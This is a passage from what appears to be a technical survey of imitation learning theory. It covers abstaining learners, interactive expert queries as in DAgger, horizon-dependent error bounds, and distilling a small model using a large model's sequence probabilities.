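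Letting the learner stop helps little if it stops constantly. Goel and colleagues limit how often it stops in the training environment but not in the new one. If the two environments differ greatly, the learner could stop in nearly every episode. They also assume that the expert can take over at any moment without any drawback.

The most demanding requirement is an expert who answers questions during practice, as in DAgger. Foster and colleagues prove that when the expert is in the class and one network handles every step, no interactive method improves on cloning's bound for every class. They also construct a two-step task in which the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger learns this task in a few episodes, while learners limited to recordings need more episodes the more complex the first move is. This suggests that asking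 the expert questions helps a weak learner most where mistakes can be repaired. When the expert is outside the class, the barrier of order $H$ applies to some interactive methods, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether others avoid it.

When a small model learns from a large one, the expert's probabilities are easy to obtain, and they can be used for more than the step-by-step mixing described above. Rohatgi and colleagues show that averaging the two models' probabilities for the whole sequence, before taking the logarithm, reduces the multiplier to a constant. Even on a sequence the learner gets disastrously wrong, the loss is then at most $\log 2$ higher than under the expert's own probabilities. The learner also has to solve only one maximisation instead of comparing all pairs of policies. Their hardness theorem does not cover learners that see the expert's probabilities, but they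 still doubt that anyone can do this maximisation efficiently in the worst case.
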